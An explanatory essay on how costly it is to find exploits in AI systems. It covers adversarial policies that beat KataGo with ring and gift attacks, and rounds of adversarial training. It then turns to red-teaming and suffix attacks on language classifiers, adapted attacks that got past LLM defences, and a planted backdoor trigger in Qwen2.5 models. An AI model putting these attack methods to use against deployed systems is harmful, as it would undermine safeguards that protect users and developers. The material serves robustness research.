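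When a Go program looks ahead, it normally predicts its opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own. The adversary instead runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore had to be able to run that network on any position, but they didn't need to read its weights.

An untrained adversary loses almost every game against a strong opponent, which gives it little to learn from. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a later version whenever the adversary was winning often enough. Once it could beat the final version with KataGo's search turned off, they gradually increased KataGo's search visits.

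The researchers' first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo only when KataGo did little or no search, by tricking it into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

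A new adversary trained against the patched KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days, 109 times as many as the first. Most of the increase came from training it to beat KataGo with search, which is a harder target. It could beat KataGo at one visit, meaning without search, after 164 GPU-days. For an opponent that doesn't search, the patch therefore raised the compute needed for an exploit roughly eightfold.

### The ring

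In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the weak group inside first, which amateurs do almost every time. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

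The adversary loses to amateur Go players, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by playing better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs it had not trained against.

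The adversary's win rate falls only slowly as KataGo searches more. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as much search as in the main experiment, and a single move would take over an hour on a high-end home computer.

Wang and colleagues estimated that the adversary took 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, an overlapping group, recalculated KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to 10%. Both figures are upper limits on the minimum compute needed for an exploit, because someone may find one that needs less. A trivial upper limit is 100%, since anyone could use as much compute as KataGo's developers did, train an equally strong program and win half the games.

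### How far this resembles a consistency violation

KataGo's own estimates can expose its mistake, much as in the recommended-move check in chess. If its estimate drops from 99% to almost nothing after its preferred move and one reply, either the first estimate or the choice of move was wrong. Someone who can't play Go could find the contradiction in a log of the estimates. (An estimate of 99% allows for an occasional loss, but not for losing nearly every game this way.)

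Tseng and colleagues constructed an even clearer example for another Go program from two small-board positions that differ by one stone. Black is winning in both. With 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning in the position with a ring and a 1.7% chance in the one where the stone broke the ring. As with Lan's added stones, a strong Go player has to confirm that Black wins both.

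The effort involved is harder to compare, because a consistency tester can set up any position and needs only one contradiction, whereas the adversary has to steer a whole game and win it. Once people knew about the rings, they could build positions by hand that the program misjudged, so 2,223 GPU-days is probably far more than it would take to find one bad evaluation. But an exploit keeps producing failures after the search has ended. Spread over a million won games, the training comes to about three minutes of GPU time per game, plus the compute needed to play it.

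### Retraining on known positions

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs known to make it fail. Starting in December 2022, KataGo played 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions containing rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples.

Retraining cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%. Tseng's group then retuned the adversary using 8% as much computing as the defence, and it won 92% of games. That share of computing is small partly because the comparison counts all of the defended network's training, most of which was ordinary play unrelated to rings.

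When KataGo searches more, the retuned adversaries win less often. These are the ring attacks on four successive versions, with training measured in GPU-days:

| KataGo version | KataGo's training | Adversary's total training | Share | Newly added | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10% | 2,223 | 97% | not given |
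| May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 13% | 1,155 | 47% | not given |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 9% | 293 | 75% | 56% |

The last two adversaries both started from the May 2023 one, so their totals include its training.

The adversary's total training was 65% higher for the last version than for the first, but KataGo's own training had nearly doubled, so the ratio between them barely changed. The adversary's newly added training didn't rise. Beating the May 2024 version took only 293 GPU-days, even though that version had also trained on positions from the December attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December adversary took longer because its training schedule was drawn out and it had settled on a narrow variant that was hard to improve. The May adversary also did better than the December one against the December version,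 winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%. The compute needed to beat KataGo therefore depends at least as much on luck and on how the attackers trained as on the strength of the defence.

Tseng's group also found a different kind of attack, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. This can bring a dead group of the adversary's stones back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, and took about 6% as much compute as training that version. That version is already superhuman at 64 visits. The attack became much less effective beyond about 1,000 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the Go expert could reproduce it at one visit but failed several times at 256 and 512.

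### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Retraining on hand-written positions covers only attacks that someone has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried iterated adversarial training, in which a defender trains against the latest adversary, a new adversary trains against the improved defender, and so on. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

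The costs in GPU-days, and the most search each adversary trained against, were:

| Round | Training the defender | Training the adversary | Highest defender visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

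At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained on. But the final adversary beat the final defender in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and in 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries used rings. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender.

The final adversary took 26% as much compute to train as the defender, whose total of 28,296 GPU-days includes all the adversaries it had trained against. Without those adversaries in the defender's total, the figure would be about 33%. If we count only the adversary's training in round nine, it is less than 4%.

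A real attacker wouldn't have seen the earlier rounds, so Tseng's group also trained a fresh adversary against the final defender. It started from the 164-GPU-day version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned ring attacks, and it learned its own kind. With 1,401 GPU-days of training, just under 5% of the defender's total, it won 81% of games against the defender at 512 visits. The adversary used 600 visits in those games, but it didn't win only by searching more than the defender, since it still won 13% of games with no search.

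### Did defeating KataGo become more expensive?

Retraining probably increased the compute needed to defeat KataGo at high search settings. The fresh adversary won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits, and it had stopped improving with training. The original adversary, trained for 2,223 GPU-days, won 97% of games against undefended KataGo at that setting. Tseng's group trained another adversary against the final defender, starting from the finished original adversary, for a total of 2,434 GPU-days. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096.

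At low search settings, there is no sign that retraining increased the compute needed to defeat KataGo. The new adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit undefended KataGo. Moving up to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute, mostly because each practice game takes more compute when the defender searches four times as much, as we saw with chess engines.

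The failure at 4,096 visits is harder to interpret. The defender still had weaknesses at that setting, since the ninth adversary won 59% of games against it. The compute needed to play games doesn't fully explain the failure. The fresh adversary may have become stuck on a strategy that only works against shallow search. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a much better strategy, so more training might have helped the fresh one too. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict whether it would.

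The best estimate of the increase in compute compares the two adversaries that work when the Go program uses a lot of search. The original took 2,223 GPU-days and the ninth-round one took 7,337, or 3.3 times as much for a lower win rate. This estimate is still uncertain because the ninth-round total includes earlier rounds that a more direct attacker might not need.

The defence also cost some playing strength. At 4,096 visits, undefended KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defender.

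### Why it is cheap to defend against a known attack

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them (5,114 GPU-days compared with 282). The ratio varied from about 4 in the first round to about 150 in the fourth. The researchers stopped the rounds for different reasons, including a limited budget, so the ratio can't show a trend.

A frozen adversary repeats more or less the same trick, so the defender only has to learn the right response to it. The adversary has to find a new trick against an opponent that has just learned to beat it, so at first it has very few wins to learn from. In round four, it won 3% of games when the defender used 64 visits, and it didn't seem to be improving, so the researchers had to start again at 4 visits and work back up.

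A defence against one attack often doesn't work against the next. When KataGo's developer added positions from the December 2023 attacks, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring attack's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096. The new ring attack, which took 293 GPU-days, came after that. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the others, but KataGo apparently learns something closer to a set of individual shapes. Nobody has worked out exactly what its network computes.

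Both the defender and the adversary generalised somewhat to opponents they had never trained against, though. The final defender from the nine rounds lost only 5% of games to the December 2023 ring adversary, and the ninth-round adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The defender's result may mean that training against a variety of live opponents protects better than training on hand-written positions. But the December adversary nearly always builds the same inner shape, so it may just be easy to resist.

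A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that retraining could remove, or so many misjudgments that another exploit would always exist. The evidence so far falls between the two. Nearly all the reliable attacks use rings, which suggests one large weakness, but nine rounds of retraining didn't remove it.

Tseng's group think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. If finding the attacks takes 18 times as much computing as training against them, it would use about 95% of the total. Reducing the computing needed to find attacks would therefore help far more than reducing the computing needed for training, but it would also help anyone who wants to beat the program.

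### A different network

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that uses a transformer, which can directly compare distant parts of the board. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the researchers estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits.

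The transformer still had the weakness. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retuning. After 409 GPU-days of retuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

However, the attack took a lot of compute compared with training the program it defeated. Training the transformer took only 563 GPU-days. The retuning alone took 73% as much compute, and the adversary's total training took 467% as much. The ratio of attack compute to training compute can therefore be low just because the developer used a lot of compute for training, or high because the developer used little.

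More training didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng's group tested the transformer, and a small convolutional program trained for comparison, at various stages of training. Both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger overall. Tseng's group suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that sets up these positions.

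### Work since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network with transformer layers between convolutional ones. They set up 24 openings that already contained a ring and had the original adversary play each one 30 times. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%.

The mixed network clearly handles these rings better, but it still predicts their outcome poorly. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predicting 0 everywhere would give an error of about 1. They didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, so their result doesn't show how much training an adversary would need to defeat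 it. KataGo's retrained versions also did well against the old adversary until someone retuned that adversary.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, says the search behind the KataGo attacks takes a lot of compute. It describes a method called MADRID that, without training an adversary, looks for situations where a game-playing program fails. Finding such situations is closer to consistency testing than to winning whole games. If the method works in Go, it could reduce the larger side of the 18-to-1 ratio.

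KataGo has continued to improve, and in April 2026 its training site announced a new large network that it describes as very strong. The newest version targeted in a published attack dates from May 2024, and nobody seems to have published an attack on any of the 2025 or 2026 networks. So we don't know whether two more years of training have made KataGo harder to exploit.

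## Does adversarial training keep exploits expensive in language and image models?

Retraining KataGo protected it against known attacks, but new versions of those attacks soon beat it again. Several groups have studied the same problem in text and image classifiers. These take far less compute to train and attack than a Go program, so researchers can repeat an experiment on models of many sizes.

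Most successful attacks on these classifiers are also consistency violations. A spam email is still spam after someone adds a few meaningless words, so a filter that catches the original but lets the altered copy through is inconsistent.

### How long people take to find a failure

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject any continuation of a story in which a character gets hurt. They paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss, trained it on those examples and repeated the process. Some contractors had a tool that used the classifier's internals to suggest edits. The average number of minutes a contractor needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals, was:

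| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find an exploit, with or without the tool, but the tool offset most of that gain. A contractor with the tool needed only 6 more minutes against the retrained classifier than an unaided contractor needed against the original.

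Random search would have shown no improvement. Ziegler's group also tested each version of the classifier on 100,033 ordinary story snippets, and every version missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries.

The contractors' work also took a lot of time. The training data included 1,492 examples that contractors wrote unaided and 4,904 that they wrote with the tool. At the speeds measured against the original classifier, writing these examples would have taken about 1,560 hours. Training on them made the next failure take 13 minutes longer to find with the tool. The remaining failures seemed milder, and more often implied an injury than described one. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The times in the table therefore depend on the testers as well as the classifier.

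*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, using 38,961 attempts by people to get harmful output from them. Larger models were harder to attack only if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Plain models, models instructed to behave well and models with a filter on their answers showed no trend with size.

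The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for some kinds of harmful request. The Institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. The difference is much larger than the doubling in 2022, but a comparison of two commercial models can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other safeguards.

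### Does size alone make a model robust?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used automated attacks instead of human testers, so they could cover many more models. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned each one into a classifier for up to six tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two replies, choosing the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords match and comparing the lengths of two words. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 models that already had safety training would refuse harmful requests.

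Each attack adds a short string of text to the input. One attack searches for the string at random. The other two are guided searches, and the stronger of them uses the model's internals. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. This excludes inputs the model already got wrong.

Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed. Robustness rose steadily with size only on the refusal task, which fits the earlier result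 for models trained on human feedback.

Extra computing for the attacker had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computing spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

ρ/(1 − ρ) = c · κᵃ,

where c and a depend on the model, the task and the attack. While successes are rare, ρ is close to c · κᵃ, so with a = 1, doubling the computing doubles the success rate. Once the attack nearly always works, the share of failures shrinks by the same power. A talk about the study, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, points out how straight these lines are on a suitably scaled graph. It adds that larger models start with a lower success rate and also have a smaller a, so the attacker has to pay more for each further gain. This holds for most of the combinations of model family, task and attack, but not all.

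Part of the extra compute needed to attack a larger model goes to running it. Every attack queries its target, and each query to a model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much compute. Larger Pythia models also withstood more attack steps, which is a real gain in robustness. Qwen2.5 models withstood a similar number of steps at every size, so attacking the larger ones took more compute mainly because each query did.

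### What adversarial training adds

Howe's group then trained the classifiers, which were Pythia models of every size and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 altered inputs to a pool and trained the model on a mix of 1,000 altered and ordinary inputs. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

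In the Pythia spam experiment, adversarial training that used only 0.001% of a model's pre-training compute cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%. The attack used a millionth of pre-training compute on each input, a tenth of what the training used.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing in total. Large models that started out more robust stayed more robust as training went on, but the gap didn't grow.

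The larger models may have learned more per example partly because the training schedule gave them harder examples. To use a similar amount of compute for each model, the researchers trained the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. They strengthened the attack evenly from 8 steps in a model's first round to 64 in its last. By the fifth round, the largest model was therefore training against 64-step attacks, while the smallest was training against attacks of about 13 steps.

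### When both sides double their computing

To compare attack with defence, Howe's group drew a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The horizontal axis shows the computing D that the defender spent on adversarial training. The vertical axis shows the computing A that the attacker must spend per input to succeed 2% of the time. (At that rate it takes about 50 inputs to get one success, so an exploit costs up to 50 times A.) For each model size the points lie near a straight line, which means that

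A = k · Dˢ,

where s is the slope of the line and k sets its height. With s = 1, the attacker must double A whenever the defender doubles D, and neither side gains if both double their computing.

Every model they studied had a slope below 1. If s = 0.5, for example, and the defender doubles its compute, the attacker needs only 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4 times as much as before to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If the attacker also doubles its compute, it succeeds more often. After ten doublings on both sides, each uses 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, but the attacker needs only 32 times as much to stay at 2%. With 32 times what it needs, it succeeds about 40% of the time if a = 1 in the earlier formula. To hold the attacker at 2%, the defender would have to quadruple its compute each time the attacker doubled.

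The lines for larger models are higher, which means that at the same D, a larger model takes more compute to attack. This is why Howe and colleagues think the defence could eventually win. If the lines keep rising as models grow, at some size an attack on a single input will take more compute than all of the adversarial training.

However, the lines would rise somewhat even if larger models weren't any more robust. Suppose a model is ten times as large, but needs the same number of training rounds and falls to the same number of attack steps. D and A both increase tenfold, so their ratio doesn't change. On the graph, each point moves up and to the right by equal amounts. Because the line's slope is less than 1, the larger model's line sits above the smaller one's, by a factor of 10^(1 − 0.5) ≈ 3.2 in our example. For A to rise relative to D, larger models must also need fewer training rounds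 or withstand more attack steps.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyses the Pythia data and suggests that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training. The computing needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. If every size needed the same number of rounds, the exponent would be about 1. At 0.60, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much computing for defence. It also needs ten times as much for pre-training, because all the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so its ratio of defensive to pre-training computing is about 40% of the smaller model's.

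The problem with the training schedule also affects the exponent, and Canale notes that the training recipe varied with size. The exponent may also be too low for larger models. Canale proves that if the total cost is a sum of several power laws, its exponent can only rise as models grow, so a fit to small models underestimates it for larger ones. Suppose the cost of correcting one kind of failure is 100n^0.4 and the cost of correcting another is n^1.2, where n is size relative to the smallest model. At n = 1, nearly all of the total cost comes from the first kind, and the exponent is about 0.41. At n = 1,000, most of it comes from the second kind, and the exponent is about 0.97.

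### Image classifiers

Adversarial training has been used for longer on image models, where extra computing seems to help much less. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures a model still labels correctly after an attacker with full access to the model makes small changes to the pixels. The best published robust accuracy had risen from 44% to 71% in about six years.

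Among the best of their own models at each level of computing C, robust accuracy in per cent followed

accuracy ≈ 50.86 · C^0.01.

A thousand times as much computing multiplies accuracy by only 1000^0.01 ≈ 1.07, which would raise a model from 60% to 64%. Going from 60% to 66% would take about 14,000 times as much. These multiples are very uncertain because the exponent is so small and the paper rounds it. With an exponent of 0.015, reaching 66% would take about 570 times as much computing, and with 0.005 about 190 million times as much. The data also cover only a hundredfold range of computing.

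This law describes the training methods that Debenedetti's group tried, and better methods can beat it. By their formula, going from 71% to 72% would take about four times as much compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) gained about a point over the previous best method with no extra compute, by choosing a smaller model and a better balance between model size and data. With more compute, they reached 74%. They trained that model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ operations.

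Bartoldson's group modelled the error that remains after training as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The researchers also let B and E depend on how realistic the artificial pictures are. Enlarging the model shrinks the first term and adding data shrinks the second, but neither reduces E. The researchers predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with perfect data. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model used. Those operations would take 25,000 modern graphics processors about 3,000 years.

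People also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures in a small trial. For about 10% of the pictures, the changes had made the original label wrong. For example, a picture of a horse might no longer look like one. A changed answer on such a picture isn't a consistency violation, just as it isn't when a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question. If testers don't remove these cases, even a perfect model will appear to fail.

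Robust accuracy measures how often a model withstands attack, not how much effort an attack takes. But at 74%, the model fails on about one picture in four under attack, so a tester running the standard attacks needs only about four pictures to find a failure.

Larger models have done somewhat better since. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that a model with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples, reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, more than 10 points above earlier work. Without an attack it labels 83.9% of pictures correctly, so the attack makes it mislabel about 15% of the pictures it would otherwise get right. A tester therefore needs six or seven correctly labelled pictures to find one that the attack changes. The attacker could change each pixel only half as much as in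 Bartoldson's tests, though, so the two scores aren't comparable. The model is also well short of the 10 to 100 billion parameters that Bubeck and Sellke speculatively estimated for this task.

Adding data without enlarging the model has limits too. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) examined networks built so that their output can never change by more than the input does. More training data helped at first, but the gains eventually shrank unless the networks also grew.

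### Does more reasoning time help?

Zaremba's group tested a different defence, letting a model reason for longer before it answers. They used two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks. In one set of tests, the attacker controlled part of a mathematical question and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero, though in some cases it rose at first.

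More reasoning helped the model resist attacks when the task had a clear right answer. It didn't reliably help when the model had to judge whether a reply broke a content policy, since attackers could look for borderline requests on which even human reviewers disagreed. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can use extra time to apply a clear law more carefully but not to fix a vague one. Consistency checks are among the clear tasks, because the rule defines exactly which answers conflict.

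Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the intermediate steps were exposed, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This could happen because each visible step gives the attacker another chance to corrupt the reasoning. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of corruption, and one corrupted step is enough for the attack to succeed, it succeeds about 10% of the time with 100 steps and 63% of the time with 1,000. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and models that use outside tools may still be vulnerable.

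Reasoning seems to work better alongside adversarial training than in place of it. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training. Models that were already robust, for example because of adversarial training, gained more. Less robust models also benefited when the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes, which kept the inputs closer to the training data.

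A developer pays for adversarial training once per model, whereas longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive, including answers to people who aren't attacking the model. Testers also pay for the longer reasoning, as they do when testing chess engines that search more nodes.

### Known, adapted and new attacks

How well adversarial training protects a model depends on how much a new attack differs from those used in training. The protection holds up well against a stronger version of the same attack. Howe's classifiers were trained against attacks of up to 64 steps, and the protection carried over to 128-step attacks at every model size. The classifiers also became more robust to the weaker of the two guided attacks, which was not used in their training.

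The protection carried over less well from weak attacks to strong ones. Training small Pythia models against random text lowered the strongest attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had just learned to discount strange text at the end of an input, and that larger models had less need to learn this.

The defence weakened when the added text was moved from the end of the input, where it had been when the classifiers were trained. When the text appeared 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly with further training or stopped improving. When it came at the start, no model of any size was reliably protected. The slope in the contest between attack and defence was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.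 Larger models therefore cope better with a slightly adapted attack, but the experiments provide no evidence that they can cope with a sufficiently different one.

The pattern extends beyond classifiers. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Under Pressure* that another group adapted its attacks to 12 recent defences of language models and got past them more than 90% of the time, although the failure rates reported in the original tests were near zero. Ehghaghi's group also found that a compute-heavy attack needed 20 times as much computing against a model of 7 billion parameters as against one of 0.5 billion, while a lighter attack needed only 2.8 times as much. A defence can therefore greatly increase the computing needed for one attack while only slightly increasing it for the least demanding exploit.

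Canale's other experiment shows that training removes a flaw much more reliably when the defender knows what to train against. Canale planted a hidden flaw in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so that a particular trigger caused unwanted behaviour. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the flaw. General safety training without the trigger left it in place at four of the five sizes. The pilot was small and the flaw was artificial, but the gap is similar to the one in Go, where finding a new attack took far more compute than training against it.

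None of these scaling laws includes the effort of inventing an attack. Howe's graph plots the compute needed to run a known attack against one input, but a person can come up with the idea of moving the attack text while using almost no compute. Adapted and new attacks may depend more on human time than on compute, and apart from experiments like Ziegler's, researchers have rarely measured how that time changes after each round of training.

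## How many queries must any search make?

The effort measured so far depends on the search method used, and someone could invent a better one. Researchers in property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, look for limits that apply to every method, including those not yet invented. They ask how few queries are enough to decide whether a function has a property or is far from having it.

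The tester treats the function as a black box. It submits an input, which counts as one query, and sees the output but not how the function produced it. A function is ε-far from a property if at least a fraction ε of its values would have to change for it to have the property. (This is a distance between functions, not the distance discussed earlier from an ordinary input to the nearest error.) A tester must accept any function that has the property and reject any function that is ε-far from it, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. For functions in between, either answer is allowed.

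### A minimum of about 1/ε

Suppose a model passes some check everywhere, and a copy of it has its answers changed on a share ε of inputs, so that the copy is ε-far from passing. A tester can tell the two apart only by querying one of the changed inputs. Until then, every answer matches the original's, so the earlier answers don't reveal which inputs were changed, and a guided search does no better than a list of inputs written in advance.

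If defects can go anywhere, an adversary can put them on the inputs the tester is least likely to query, so a tester with q queries hits one with probability at most qε. To be right about both models two times out of three, the tester must hit a defect at least a third of the time, so q must be at least 1/(3ε).

Fischer's *A basic lower bound for property testing* (2024) proves a version of this for every property that some functions have and others are far from having. If some function is at distance α from the property, the minimum number of queries is α/(3ε), or about 167 when α = 1/2 and ε = 0.1%. People in the field had long taken the result for granted, but Fischer knew of no published proof that covered every case.

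This minimum applies only when the tester must rely on queries and has no pattern to suggest where the defects are. The genetic algorithm for chess did better than random search because bad positions resembled one another, and someone who can read a model's weights isn't limited to queries.

### Testing whether a function is linear

Some checks come close to this minimum however many possible inputs there are. The classic example is the linearity test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published in 1993. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. Suppose f is a program that should multiply by 7, using whole numbers that wrap around after a huge maximum, as hours do on a clock. The tester picks x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x + y, and checks whether the first two answers add up to the third.

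If the program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the test fails about 3ε of the time. Each of the three inputs is random on its own, so the program has a chance ε of answering each one wrongly, and a single wrong answer always breaks the equation. With ε = 1%, at least 2.94% of tests fail, so finding a violation takes about 34 tests, or 102 queries.

It is harder to see why a function can't be far from every linear function and still pass nearly every test. If there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, the tester queries almost none of them. Suppose the test fails with probability η. For any x, each choice of y gives an estimate, f(x + y) − f(y), of what f(x) should be. Let g(x) be the most common estimate.

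- **The functions f and g rarely differ.** If f(x) isn't the most common estimate, at least half of the choices of y disagree with it, and each disagreement is a failed test. So f and g differ on at most a share 2η of inputs.
- **The estimates mostly agree.** Two random estimates for the same x can differ only if one of two random tests fails, so they agree with probability at least 1 − 2η. The most common estimate therefore makes up at least that share.
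- **The function g is linear if η is below 1/6.** For any x and y, pick a random z and look at the estimates f(x + y + z) − f(y + z) for x, f(y + z) − f(z) for y, and f(x + y + z) − f(z) for x + y. The chance that any of them isn't the most common one is at most 6η, which is less than 1, so some z makes all three the most common. The first two add up to the third, so g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).

Therefore, if a function fails a fraction η of the tests and η is less than 1/6, the function is within 2η of a linear one. It follows that a function that is ε-far from linear must fail at least ε/2 or 1/6 of the tests, whichever is smaller. These bounds depend on fractions of the inputs rather than their total number, so the tester needs no more queries when the domain grows.

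Several consistency checks behave the same way for a simpler reason. Each chess position can be paired with its mirror image, and each question with its negation. Changing one answer in each inconsistent pair removes every violation, so if a function is at distance ε, meaning that a fraction ε of its answers must change to make it consistent, then a fraction 2ε of the pairs are inconsistent. Random search therefore takes about 1/ε queries per violation, whether there are a thousand positions or 10⁴⁰.

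### A worse record should not help

Other rules, such as monotonicity, take more queries to test. Fluri's group found that GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes broke this rule by being more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes. Suppose each case is described by n yes-or-no facts, where "yes" always counts against the suspect, and let f be 1 if the model refuses bail and 0 if it grants it. Then f is monotone if changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns a 1 into a 0.

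Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron proposed the edge tester in 1998. It picks a random case, changes one random fact, and compares the two decisions. It needs on the order of n/ε queries, so unlike the linearity test, it needs more when cases contain more facts.

For example, suppose a model ignores every fact except one conviction, and grants bail exactly when the suspect has it. Half of its decisions would have to change to make it monotone, which is about as far from monotone as a model can be. But the edge tester detects a violation only when it changes that one fact, which happens on average once in n tests. With 10,000 facts, finding a violation would take 10,000 tests on average.

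Changing many facts at once, all from "no" to "yes", reduces the number of tests needed. With 100 changes per test, the backwards fact is among them about 1% of the time, and the average falls to 100 tests. Changing many more facts at once doesn't work in general, because nearly all cases have within about √n of n/2 "yes" facts, and all the violations may lie among those cases. Khot, Minzer and Safra proved in 2018 that a tester of this type needs only about √n/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and nobody has found a better tester.

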